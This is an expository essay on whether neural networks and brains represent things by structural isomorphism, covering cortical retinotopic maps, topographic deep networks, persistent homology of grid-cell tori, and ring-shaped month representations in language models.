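In an artificial network, researchers can change a pattern of activation and rerun the computation, so it is easier to test whether a match affects the result. It can still be hard to tell what the network's states match. In a 2021 study of the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional map of perceived colours. They found a modest but statistically significant match, with terms for similar colours producing similar activations.

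Williams considers two ways a model could show such a match without representing colours. The match could be a coincidence, although this becomes less plausible as the structure grows. It could also be a by-product of a match with something else. The models learned from text, and the way people use words such as "turquoise" and "navy" may mirror the relations among colours. If so, activations that match the patterns of word use would also match the colours, even if the model relies only on the words.

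To rule this out, Williams would first ask whether later processing responds to these relations. His example is a study by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick of how language models name capital cities. They found that a model adds a particular vector to its activations when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was about to output "China", it could produce "Beijing" instead. But the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams thinks the model might also calculate the offset between a country and its capital and apply it to another country, but he acknowledges that this is speculation.

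Even if the model does respond to the relation, its success may have nothing to do with a particular match. Distances between the states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and later processing in the frog's brain might depend on the distances between brain states. But the match with the asteroids wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

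What counts as success for a language model depends on its task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is now wrong about Poland, but it has correctly predicted what people would write. He suggests using the model's training to decide which standard applies. Initial training rewards the model for predicting the next word, whether or not the text is true. Later training based on human ratings can reward true answers because they are true. The choice of standard doesn't settle which match a model exploits, since a model trained only to predict text might do so by using a match with the world.

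He proposes altering the activations so that they match the actual capitals better and the patterns of word use worse, or the reverse, and measuring which change helps more. The test works only where the two differ. Australia probably appears in text more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja. A similar experiment on the months would be harder, because people mostly write them in calendar order.

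In 2023 Yida Chen and colleagues did part of such an experiment on two early language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained a probe, a small separate model, to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations. When they pushed the activations away from the values the probe associated with the city's true location, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations towards those values helped only slightly.

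The result shows that the changed activations affect the answer. But as Williams points out, the researchers scored the answers for truth, although neither model had been trained on human ratings, and they didn't test whether the activations might match some other structure. Cities in the same country are close together on the globe and probably also appear in similar texts. Moving Tokyo away from its true coordinates may therefore also have moved it away from the words that usually appear with it, and either change could explain the wrong answers.

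## Topographic isomorphism in brains and artificial networks

Neurons in a brain have fixed positions, and researchers can measure the distance between two of them without knowing what either responds to. This leaves little room for choosing a convenient relation between neurons afterwards, so distance measurements can disprove a claim that a piece of cortex has the layout of the visual scene. Units in most artificial networks have no positions to measure, so anyone making the same claim about a network must first specify a layout.

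### A stretched and divided map

The primary visual cortex contains the best-known retinotopic map, the kind of orderly map of the visual field that Kosslyn relied on in the imagery debate. The map's scale varies from place to place. Horton and Hoyt (1991), in *The representation of the visual field in human striate cortex*, revised the classic map of this area by Gordon Holmes. Their formula gives the magnification M, in millimetres of cortex per degree of the visual field, at an angle of E degrees from the centre of gaze:

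M = 17.3 / (E + 0.75).

At the centre of gaze, one degree (about half the width of a thumb at arm's length) gets cortex at a rate of 23 mm. Ten degrees out, the rate is only 1.6 mm. Because M changes continuously, the cortical distance between two angles E₁ and E₂ is the area under its curve:

distance = 17.3 × ln[(E₂ + 0.75) / (E₁ + 0.75)].

The step from 1 to 2 degrees therefore covers 17.3 × ln(2.75/1.75), or about 7.8 mm of cortex, while the step from 10 to 11 degrees covers about 1.5 mm. The map also doesn't preserve the order of distances. Going from 10 to 16 degrees covers about 7.7 mm, so two dots six degrees apart can be slightly closer together on the cortex than two dots one degree apart.

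This is why Lehar would call the map topological rather than topographic. But it is topological only within each half of the visual field. Each half is mapped in the opposite hemisphere, so two dots on either side of the vertical midline can almost touch in the scene while the neurons that respond to them are in different hemispheres. Nerve fibres connect the two half-maps, which may be why nobody sees a seam. Like the wires on the scrambled board, though, these fibres restore the neighbour relation only through connections, not through physical position.

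The formula simplifies by treating all directions from the centre of gaze alike. *Cortical magnification in human visual cortex parallels task performance around the visual field* (Benson, Kupers and colleagues, 2021) found that magnification also varies with direction, and that people do visual tasks better where it is greater. This correlation fits Lehar's remark that a perceiver would notice a compressed representation only as a loss of detail, since the edges of the scene don't look shrunken, but people see less there. But the correlation isn't evidence that the layout itself matters, because a larger area of cortex also contains more neurons, which might do just as well if they were scattered.

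Neurons in this area also respond best to edges at a particular orientation, and the preferred orientation usually changes gradually from one neuron to the next. Orientation and the two dimensions of position together make a three-dimensional feature family, which a flat sheet can't hold continuously and one to one, for the same reason that eight numbers can't continuously encode nine brightnesses. The cortex repeats the full range of orientations many times across its surface. It also has points called pinwheels, where all the orientations meet, so neurons very close together can prefer quite different orientations.

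Such stretched maps are common. *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High* describes the sensory maps of mammals as "approximately topological" and states that almost half of the human neocortex contains straightforward visual, auditory or bodily maps.

### Shuffling a layer

No measurement could show that an ordinary hidden layer has the wrong layout, because the order of its units is arbitrary. A little algebra proves it. Let W be the weights that the next layer applies to the activation vector h, so that the next layer receives Wh. A permutation matrix P puts a list of numbers in a different order. If h′ = Ph and W′ = WP⁻¹, then

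W′h′ = WP⁻¹Ph = Wh,

and the next layer receives exactly what it did before. For instance, three units with activations 2, 5 and 1 might feed a unit whose weights are 3, 1 and 4, which gives 6 + 5 + 4 = 15. Swapping the first and last units gives activations 1, 5 and 2 and weights 4, 1 and 3, and the total is again 15. To make the shuffled activations arise from the input in the first place, one also has to reorder the layer's incoming weights and constants. That works because each unit applies the same nonlinear function to its own total, whatever the other units do.

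A layer of 121 units has 121! possible orders, a number with 201 digits, and the network computes the same function in all of them. If some of the units each prefer one month, some of those orders put these units in calendar order. A researcher can find one by sorting the units by preferred month, but the match is then a product of the sorting. This is a spatial version of Newman's objection, since someone who chooses the positions after seeing the responses can produce nearly any layout.

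In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) fitted a self-organising map to the 4,096 activations of the penultimate layer of AlexNet, an image classifier that had already been trained. Such a map is a grid whose adjacent cells come to prefer similar inputs. Clusters of cells that preferred faces or scenes appeared on the grid, as they do in the visual cortex, though some other known features of the cortical layout did not. The result makes it more plausible that the cortex is a smooth arrangement of a shared feature space on a sheet. The positions belong to the added grid, because AlexNet's own units had none.

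Position does matter in some standard networks, such as convolutional ones. A convolutional network slides the same small filters over an image, and each filter's outputs form a grid that matches the image plane. A filter in the next layer might read a three-by-three block of cells, so shuffling the cells would change the result. Only the order of the filters is arbitrary. The grid matches the image more faithfully than the map in the visual cortex matches the visual field, because the grid has the same scale everywhere. But the grid is a system of addresses in a computer's memory, so it is topographic only if coordinates in the network's design count as positions.

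The other exception is weaker. A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, keeps an activation vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and stores these vectors in the order of the text. But attention, the operation that passes information between tokens, does not depend on this order unless something marks each token's position. Most transformers therefore add a position signal to each token, and models that generate text also block each token from receiving information from later ones. Shuffling the vectors would not change the result for any token, provided each token kept its position signal and remained blocked from the same tokens.

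In both architectures, the layout matches the arrangement of the input, so neither has a fixed position for March. In "It rained in March", the vector for March comes fourth because the word does, and in another sentence it might come first.

### Networks with a layout by design

To study layouts like the brain's, researchers assign coordinates to units and add a term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex*, did this at Stanford with a convolutional network called ResNet-18. In their version, the Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Network or TDANN, the units of all but the first convolutional layer have fixed positions on simulated sheets of cortex. The task part of the loss rewards the network for recognising altered copies of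 the same image, without category labels. The spatial part, which they weighted by 0.25 in each layer, is

SL = 1 − Corr(r, D), with D = 1/(d + 1).

Here r is the correlation between the responses of two units, d is the distance between them on the sheet, and Corr is taken over all pairs in a neighbourhood. The loss is low when the units closest together also respond most alike. An earlier version penalised the difference between r and D for each pair separately. On a small sheet, where every distance is short, that loss could be low only if nearly all the units responded alike.

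The new spatial loss reduced accuracy somewhat. A simple classifier trained on the network's outputs identified the object in an image correctly 43.9% of the time, compared with 48.5% for networks without the spatial loss. But the network developed a map of edge orientations about as smooth as a macaque's. On a score that compares nearby units with distant ones, five networks trained with the spatial loss got between 0.64 and 0.83, the macaque got 0.68, and networks without the loss got at most 0.39. The TDANN also had pinwheels, though fewer than the macaque. A later layer had patches of units selective for faces, bodies and places, similar in number and size to those in people. But it also had patches for objects, which the human data lacked, and a large place patch between the face patches, an arrangement not found in people.

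Margalit and colleagues also estimated how much wiring a brain with this layout would need. They placed imaginary fibres between the most active units of successive layers and found that a stronger spatial loss shortened their total length but also lowered accuracy. Ramachandran (2024), in *Neuroscientists use AI to simulate how the brain makes sense of the visual world*, suggests that such findings could help engineers design AI systems that use less power. The saving is hypothetical for now, because ordinary software does the same multiplications wherever a unit is on its sheet. Only hardware with real wires between neighbouring units would benefit.

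Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, applied their spatial term to weights instead of responses, which let them use it in language models as well. They arrange a layer's units on a sheet and make a separate map for each input, showing how strongly each unit weights that input. They then blur every map and compare it with the original:

L = −(1/N) Σ (Cᵢ · Cᵢ′) / (‖Cᵢ‖ ‖Cᵢ′‖),

where Cᵢ is one of N maps and Cᵢ′ is its blurred copy. Each fraction measures how similar the two are, with 1 as the maximum. Suppose a row of six units has the weights 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, and blurring replaces each run of three with its average. The row stays the same, so the fraction is 1. If the weights alternate between 1 and −1 instead, blurring reduces them to one third and minus one third, and the fraction falls to one third. Training therefore favours maps in which neighbours have similar weights.

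With layouts in the same eight places, this method lowered an image classifier's accuracy by 3%, compared with 6% for the TDANN. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because these classifiers learned from category labels and the TDANN didn't. The drop also depends on the strength of the spatial term, and reached 25% at the strongest setting. GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model, did about as well on a grammar test with the layout as without it.

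The topographic layout made models easier to compress. When Deb and colleagues set the smallest weights to zero, the topographic models lost less performance than ordinary ones. The researchers could also shrink the sheet of a language model by merging neighbouring units, much like reducing the resolution of a photograph. Cutting the weights in the topographic layers by 80% reduced GPT-Neo from 125.6 million parameters to 102.3 million with little loss of performance, especially in models with a strong layout.

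Restricting connections is another way to create a layout. *Topoformer* (2025) does this in a transformer language model and interprets the resulting maps with eight tests of grammar and meaning. Deb and colleagues found that most of their models had smoother layouts than Topoformer.

### When a spatial loss fails to produce a layout

The choice of spatial loss matters a good deal. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved robustness and functional localization in topographic CNNs through weight similarity*, compared two similar-sounding losses. They arranged 121 units of a small image classifier in an 11 by 11 grid and trained it on handwritten digits or small photographs. One loss was the average distance between the weight vectors of adjacent units. The other was 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the activations of adjacent units. They trained ten networks at each of six strengths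 of each loss, and ten ordinary networks for comparison.

Only the weight loss produced a topographic layout. Truong and Hasson measured smoothness with Moran's I, which is positive when neighbours have similar values and close to zero when values are randomly placed. It was positive for the weight loss and rose with the strength of that loss. It was negative for the activation loss, so neighbours differed more than they would by chance. Training had reduced the activation loss by making some pairs of units respond almost identically, while leaving the other pairs largely uncorrelated. The TDANN avoided this because its loss covers distant pairs as well as adjacent ones. Truong and Hasson also got clusters when they switched to a loss of that general kind.

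On the photographs, ordinary networks were right 78% of the time, those with the activation loss 77% to 78%, and those with the weight loss 74% to 77%. Networks with the weight loss were more robust, however. When the researchers added random noise to the weights between the grid and the output, accuracy on digits fell by 5% to 10% with the weight loss and by 10% to 20% with the activation loss. Ordinary networks also did worse than those with the weight loss. With noisy images, the advantage over ordinary networks was smaller and appeared mainly at the strongest setting.

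The shuffling argument still applies after training. Reordering the 121 units along with their weights would not change the network's answers. It would not change the network's average robustness either, because the noise was independent of position. The robustness presumably comes from redundancy among the weights. The spatial loss created that redundancy, and the layout only determines where on the grid the similar units are.

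Pruning the smallest weights doesn't depend on the units' positions either, but shrinking the sheet does, because it merges adjacent units. On a shuffled sheet it would merge unrelated units and probably ruin the model. Of the benefits reported for these networks, compression by merging neighbours is therefore the clearest example of one that depends on position. Even then, the positions help the engineer compress the network but don't affect the network's own computation.

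### People with different layouts

If layout matters as little in the brain as in these networks, people should be able to represent the same things with differently arranged neurons. Petre, Lindquist and Wager (2026) tested this in *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy*, using brain scans of 414 people. For each brain region, they compared the layout of activity between people and, separately, its representational geometry. Representational geometry is how dissimilar a person's activity patterns for different tasks are from one another.

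A toy region with three patches of cortex shows how two people's responses can have the same geometry but different layouts. Suppose one person's patches respond to three tasks with the patterns (2, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and another person has the same responses with the first and last patches swapped. For the first task, one person's activity is in the first patch and the other's is in the last, so the layouts don't overlap. But the geometry is identical, because in both people the first two patterns are 1 apart and their distances from the third are about 3.6 and 3.7.

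In the higher-order regions of the cortex, which combine several senses or do more abstract work, people's geometries were similar although their layouts differed considerably. Differences in layout accompanied differences in geometry only where the architecture is tightly constrained, such as in sensory and motor regions rich in myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. An earlier conference paper by the same researchers, *Common representations underlie idiosyncratic neural topographies* (2025), describes the method in more detail. It compared 207 pairs of unrelated people in 518 brain regions, using 23 task conditions ranging from games of chance to shape matching. An hour of scanning at rest gave a similar pattern, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on those tasks.

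Two layouts may differ and still both be orderly. One person's map of the visual field might be a stretched version of another's, and comparing the two patch by patch would then understate how alike they are. Petre, Lindquist and Wager (2024), in *Representational geometry, not topography, best characterizes human neural activity in transmodal brain areas*, tried to allow for this. They predicted one person's activity from another's, using either a smooth warp that keeps neighbours together or a method that matches patterns of activity without regard to neighbours. The warp worked better in sensory areas, but the pattern method worked better in higher areas, so stretching alone doesn't explain how people differ there.

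The study's explanation of where these differences come from is less well supported. Using data from 394 twins, the 2026 paper reports that geometry is less heritable than layout and more sensitive to the environment in which people develop. The 2025 paper called layout "highly heritable", but it estimated that genes explain only about 4% of the variation in layout and 1% in geometry, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. It also found no effect of a shared early environment. Noise in brain scans lowers such estimates, so the true figures may be higher, but these numbers are not strong enough evidence to establish the contrast between genes and learning.

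The main finding is strong evidence that people don't need the same layout to distinguish tasks in the same way. A person's layout could still be useful to them, for example by keeping connections between neurons short, which saves resources. The study also didn't compare anyone's layout with the structure of what it represents, so the comparison of the 23 conditions wouldn't reveal whether a region topographically matched some family of features in one person but not in another. Scans also average over very many neurons, so they would miss an orderly arrangement on a finer scale.

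### Evidence for a topographic claim

A claim that a layer of a network is laid out like the year requires positions that weren't chosen by looking at the responses. In a brain, anatomy supplies them. In a network, they have to come from the architecture or from coordinates fixed before training, as in the TDANN. Training with a spatial loss isn't enough by itself, as the striped activity in Truong and Hasson's networks shows.

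The claim then has to specify distances among the months and compare them with distances on the sheet, and it needs to hold in both directions. Moran's I measures whether nearby units respond alike, but a map can score well while repeating each month in many separate places, as the visual cortex repeats orientations. Truong and Hasson also measured how far apart units with similar responses are, which detects such repetition. The networks with the activation loss did badly on this measure too. On digits, with a loose definition of similarity, their similar units were up to 5.64 grid steps apart on average, compared with 5.56 when the researchers placed an ordinary network's units at random. Random placement is the right baseline for any such measure because some neighbours will match by luck.

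The match is topological if it only places units for neighbouring months next to each other. A topographic match also requires that units for January and March be about twice as far apart as units for January and February, wherever they are on the sheet. A patch of units that all respond to months would not be enough for either kind of match. Like the face patches in the TDANN, it would show that units for a category are grouped together, but not that their arrangement within the patch reflects the relations among the category's members.

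The claim that the network relies on this layout needs further evidence, namely an outcome that changes when the units move and their weights move with them. By the algebra above, an ordinary layer has no such outcome. One could exist in a brain, where longer connections use more energy and delay signals, on a chip with physical wires, or under damage that destroys everything within a small area.

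Evidence that one unit responds to one feature supports localisation, which is a different claim from topographic isomorphism. If twelve units each respond to a single month, the months are localised, and they remain so if the units are shuffled, but not if the activation space is rotated. Conversely, the primary visual cortex has an orderly map of the visual field even though a spot of light activates many neurons and each of those neurons also responds to other spots nearby.

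The clustering of similar units on the grid is easy to confuse with having one unit per feature, because both can be called "localization". Truong and Hasson use "functional localization" for the clustering, and Deb and colleagues likewise call the representations in their networks "localized". Reading either phrase as one unit per feature would get the results almost backwards, because a spatial loss that makes neighbouring units more alike tends to spread each feature over more units.

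## Topological isomorphism in activation space

A topological match in activation space is between whole states of a network and the features they represent, regardless of where the network's units are located. For example, if the state for March is next to the states for February and April, and so on through the year, the states have the same neighbour relations as the months.

Looking for topological isomorphism in activation space changes Lehar's question, because he used "topological" to describe a physical medium. A ring of months in activation space would not meet his standard if the units were physically scattered at random. The ring comes closer to Shepard and Chipman's second-order isomorphism, but it preserves only which things are neighbours instead of the full ranking of similarities.

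### What survives a change of coordinates

One reason to look for topology is that the coordinates of activation space are partly arbitrary. Shuffling a layer's units doesn't change the network's output if the next layer's weights compensate. The same is true of any smooth change of coordinates g with a smooth inverse, provided the next layer undoes g before computing its usual function F, because F(g⁻¹(g(h))) = F(h) for any activation vector h. Someone who thinks an interpretation should depend only on what the network computes may conclude that it should be the same in every coordinate system.

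This rules out most of what researchers usually measure, because distances, angles and the number of active units all change with g. Close to any one state, g preserves only the number of independent directions in which a small change affects the next layer. For example, if a layer of 100 units influences the next one only through three numbers, it does so in all coordinates. On a larger scale, topology is also preserved. If the states that lead to a given output form a loop or two separate pieces, they still do after any smooth change of coordinates.

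The mathematics is sound, but the premise assumes more than it appears to. Real networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which gives the coordinates defined by the units a special role. If the choice of coordinates were completely free, it would also be meaningless to ask whether one unit carries a feature, since that question refers to particular coordinates. The argument is a good reason to value topological findings, but not to ignore other findings.

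### Growing balls around the months

*Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* explains that topology distinguishes the digit 0 from the digit 8 because the 0 has one loop and the 8 has two. The activations for the twelve months are separate points, which have no loops, so continuity alone can't distinguish a ring of them from a disordered cluster. To find a ring, a researcher needs either activations between those for the months or a distance within which points count as joined.

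Researchers use persistent homology to study the shape of a set of sampled points at every scale. They place a ball around each point, grow all the balls at the same rate, and connect points whose balls overlap. At each size, they count the separate pieces, the loops, and the voids, which are enclosed hollows like the inside of a football. Features that last over a wide range of sizes probably belong to the shape the points came from, while brief ones are more likely to be accidents of sampling. They draw each feature as a bar whose length shows the range of sizes over which it lasts, and call the set of bars a barcode.

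*Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) describes the usual shortcut, which needs only the distances between points. At scale τ, the method joins every two points at most τ apart. It fills in a triangle once all three sides are present, and a solid shape with more corners once every two of its corners are joined.

The two-unit code for the months, cos(30x°) and sin(30x°), places them on a circle of radius 1. The straight-line distance between two months k steps apart in the calendar is 2 sin(15k°).

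| Scale τ | Months joined | Pieces | Loops | Voids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.52 | None | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.52 | One step apart | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.00 | Up to two steps apart | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.41 | Up to three steps apart | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.73 | Up to four steps apart | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1.93 | Up to five steps apart | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loop appears when neighbouring months join. It disappears at 1.73, when January, May and September form a triangle that covers the middle of the ring. Three other triangles also cover the middle at 1.73, and the four triangles enclose three voids between them. The voids last for only 0.20, compared with 1.21 for the loop, so a researcher would rightly ignore them.

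By contrast, the network with one unit per month has no loop at any scale. Its states are all equally far apart, so every pair joins and every triangle fills at the same distance threshold.

A barcode also doesn't record which point is which. If January and July swapped places on the ring, the barcode would stay the same, but the months would no longer be in calendar order. Anyone claiming an isomorphism therefore has to check the order too. Gupta and colleagues did this for the weekday circle by finding the shortest closed route through the average states for the seven days. The route followed calendar order, which would happen one time in 360 if the arrangement were random.

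### The grid-cell torus

The best evidence for this kind of structure in a brain comes from grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that help an animal keep track of its position. Each grid cell fires at many places in a room, which form a regular hexagonal pattern. Cells in the same group, called a module, have patterns with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted relative to one another. When a rat walks one full spacing along the pattern in either of two directions, the whole module should therefore return to its starting state. The module's possible states would then form a patch whose opposite edges are joined, which is a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

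Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for this torus in recordings of 7,671 neurons from three rats. The rats foraged in a square box 1.5 metres wide, ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, and slept. The researchers identified six modules and excluded cells that also responded to head direction, leaving 65 to 149 cells per module for the recordings in the box.

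They treated each moment as a point in a space with one axis per cell. For each module and condition, they kept the 15,000 moments with the most activity and reduced each to six numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They then selected 1,200 representative points and calculated the barcode.

A torus has one piece, two independent loops (one around the tube and one around the hole) and one void, inside the tube. While the rats foraged in the box, all six modules had four long bars, one for the piece, two for the loops and one for the void. For comparison, the researchers shifted each cell's spikes in time by a random amount, which keeps the cell's firing pattern but destroys its coordination with other cells. None of 1,000 such shuffles produced bars as long as the real ones.

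The barcode alone doesn't prove that the shape is a torus, because a hollow ball with two hoops attached also has one piece, two loops and one void. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* gives the conditions under which these counts do identify a torus. The shape must be two-dimensional everywhere, have no edges or singular points, and be orientable, which means that left and right stay consistent across it. The ball with hoops doesn't meet the first condition, because its hoops are one-dimensional.

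Gardner and colleagues therefore also used the two loops to give each state a pair of angles, like latitude and longitude on the torus. Nearly every cell fired in a single region of the torus. These regions stayed in much the same places when the rats moved from the box to the wheel track, shifting by an average of 31.5 degrees, compared with 135.8 when the researchers shuffled the cells. These results are much stronger evidence than the four bars alone.

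The room is a flat square with edges and no holes, so the torus is not a copy of it. Because a module returns to the same state at many places, the map from places to states is many-to-one and can't be an isomorphism. The map preserves neighbour relations only within small regions. However, several modules with different spacings could together identify a place. If one module repeats every three steps along a corridor and another every four, their joint state repeats only after twelve.

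The torus also appears when the animal is not walking around a room. Gardner and colleagues found it in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. They did not find it in one module during either kind of sleep, perhaps because they had recorded only 72 of its cells. In another, they could detect it during slow-wave sleep only after restricting the analysis to 69 cells that fire in bursts. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports the torus in mice that moved in only one dimension, running on a wheel with their heads fixed. The structure therefore seems to come largely from the network itself.

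The timing of the activity matters too. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) concludes from recordings and a simple model that neural oscillations play a key role in producing the torus. Hexagonal firing maps alone may therefore not be enough to produce it.

### Deriving the torus from the task

*The Principle of Isomorphism* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why grid-cell activity has the topology of a torus and not another topology. Its principle is that the mathematical structure of a task constrains the topology of the states a brain uses to do it. The paper derives the torus in two ways.

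The first derivation starts from distance. The world that a rat walks on is locally flat, so they require the surface of neural states to be flat too. They also assume that it is finite in extent, because firing rates are limited, and that it has no edge and is orientable. The Gauss–Bonnet theorem says that for any finite surface without an edge,

∫ K dA = 2πχ.

Here K is the curvature at each point, and the integral adds it up over the surface. χ is the Euler characteristic, a whole number that depends only on topology. If the surface is divided into polygons, χ is the number of corners minus edges plus faces. A cube, which is topologically a sphere, has χ = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. On a flat surface K is zero everywhere, so χ must be zero. The only finite surfaces without a boundary that have χ = 0 are the torus and the Klein bottle, and the Klein bottle is not orientable.

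A torus can be intrinsically flat, unlike the surface of an ordinary doughnut. A sheet of paper rolls into a tube without stretching, and in four or more dimensions the ends of the tube can also be joined without stretching. Activation space has more than enough dimensions for this.

The second derivation starts from path integration, the process of working out one's position by adding up one's movements. Walking east and then north leads to the same place as walking north and then east, so the corresponding operations on the neural states should commute. If these operations vary continuously and the states form a single finite surface, group theory again implies that the surface is a torus.

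Both derivations are valid, but the first depends heavily on the assumption that there is no edge. Without it, a flat square patch would also qualify, because it is finite and orientable. Xu and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that an edge would interrupt a continuous representation of space. This argument is reasonable for a code that an animal reuses in places of any size, but less convincing for a single room, where the code could stop at the walls.

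Despite the principle's name, the map from task to brain is only a homomorphism for a single module. Xu and colleagues allow it to be either an isomorphism or a homomorphism. Suppose a module repeats every 50 cm along a corridor. The positions 30 cm and 80 cm then share a state, and walking 40 cm forward from either one leads to the state for 20 cm. The code preserves the addition of movements but not which repeat the animal is in.

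If bats navigate in three dimensions, the principle predicts a three-dimensional torus, but Xu and colleagues cite recordings which suggest that flying bats reuse a two-dimensional torus and align it with their current plane of motion. Xu and colleagues suggest that bats may not need the theoretical optimum. That may be true, but the principle is hard to test if any mismatch can be explained by saying that the animal's real task was simpler.

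They also built a small network with 32 output units and forced its states to lie on a torus. The units developed hexagonal firing patterns only when the torus was intermediate in size. The patterns were diffuse with a small torus and closer to square with a large one. The topology of the states therefore does not determine what the individual units respond to.

### Circles and lines from word statistics

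A language model doesn't walk through the year, so its ring of months needs a different explanation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* derives the ring from how often words appear near each other. The derivation applies to word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from these counts alone. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate frequencies. The embeddings then depend on a table whose entries are approximately

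Mᵢⱼ ≈ log[Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)].

An entry is positive if two words occur together more often than chance would predict. The main assumption is that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and March have about the same entry as June and August. Physicists call this translation symmetry because moving both months forward by the same amount does not change the entry.

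Four seasons are enough to see why a ring follows. Suppose each season has an entry of 3 with itself, 1 with its two neighbours and 0 with the opposite season:

```
         Sp  Su  Au  Wi
Spring    3   1   0   1
Summer    1   3   1   0
Autumn    0   1   3   1
Winter    1   0   1   3
```

Each row of the table is the one above it, shifted by one place. The embedding method finds the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns that are only rescaled when multiplied by the table. The eigenvectors of a table like this are always waves. Two of them, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), complete one cycle per year, and the table scales both by 3. Using them as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), which is a ring in the right order. The faster wave (1, −1, 1, −1) is scaled by only 1, so it adds a smaller ripple. The remaining pattern has the same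 value for every season, so it doesn't separate them.

The months work in the same way, with more ripples. Historical years don't wrap around, so their slowest waves trace an open curve instead of a closed one. The curve bends but is topologically a line. The predicted shapes matched well with those found in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal states of a large language model.

If the ring depended on sentences that mention two months, removing those sentences should destroy it. The researchers tested this by blanking all the entries for pairs of months in the Wikipedia table, which covered 25,000 words, and computing embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. They did not retrain a language model. The months still formed a circle in the correct order. (They left out May, presumably because it is also a common verb.)

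The ring persisted because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Pairs of months account for only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, so the yearly pattern in the rest of the vocabulary is almost unaffected. Adding a few strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to reconstruct their order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

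This helps with Williams's question of whether a model's states match the world or only the words. The ring comes from word statistics, but those statistics have the shape of a year because the seasons affect what people write about. The ring is therefore no accident, but it can't show whether a model relies on the world or only on the words. It is also weak evidence that a model calculates with months, because word embeddings have the same ring and do no such calculation.

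### Ordered quantities without an ordered line

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied quantities that have an order but don't wrap around. They used Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. For each value of a quantity, such as each level of indentation in a Python program, they averaged the model's activations. They then used principal component analysis to find how many directions were needed to capture 90% of the variation among these averages. They also trained probes to read the value from individual activations.

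| Quantity | Values | Best probe score on new examples | Directions for 90% of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column of a table | 0–8 | 98–100% correct | 1 in middle and late layers |
| Python indentation | 0–5 | 94–95% correct | 2–3 in the Gemma models |
| Row of a table | 0–14 | 75–82% correct | 1–4 |
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 53–57% correct | 1 in middle and late layers |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten | 0–8 | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

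A probe can partly predict the sizes of numbers from a network's activations, but the average activations don't follow any clear order. A quantity can therefore be readable from a network without the activations matching it topologically.

A single dominant direction isn't enough to show that values lie along a line either. In Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for bracket depths 2 to 10 all point in nearly the same direction, while the average for depth 0 points in another. One direction could then capture most of the variation just by separating zero from the other depths, which would form two clusters instead of a line. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge that averages can also hide how individual states are spread out. Table columns are a more convincing case because the probes could also distinguish the nine values.

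When the researchers swapped activations along the top three directions between examples with different values, the probes' accuracy on table columns fell by 65 to 83 percentage points. Swapping along three random directions reduced it by less than one point. This confirms that the information is concentrated in the top three directions, but the researchers tested only the probes, not the text the models produce.

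### Exact distances or only neighbours

Representational similarity analysis keeps much more information about a set of states than persistent homology, which reduces the set to a few counts. A researcher records the activity pattern for each stimulus and puts the distance between every two patterns in a matrix. If the stimuli are the twelve months, there are 66 distances. The researcher can compare this matrix with one from another brain, a model, or the calendar. The two systems can have different numbers of neurons because the matrix contains only distances between patterns.

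Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, asked how much of this geometry is worth keeping. Two people's brains might keep the same stimuli close together but place unrelated ones at different distances. Very small distances are also unreliable, because measurement noise can be as large as they are. Their topological version of the analysis therefore transforms each distance d with a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u:

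- if d ≤ l, the new value is 0;
- if l < d < u, it is (d − l)/(u − l);
- if d ≥ u, it is 1.

Thresholds that are far apart preserve most of the geometry, while thresholds that are almost equal leave only a graph of which stimuli are neighbours.

Squashing the ring of months to 70% of its height illustrates the difference. Opposite months were all 2 apart and are now between 1.4 and 2 apart, so the matrix has changed. Neighbouring months are between 0.37 and 0.51 apart, and no other pair is closer than 0.70, so a threshold of 0.6 gives the same twelve pairs of neighbours as before. Unlike a barcode, the graph also records which months are neighbours, so it would change if January and July swapped places.

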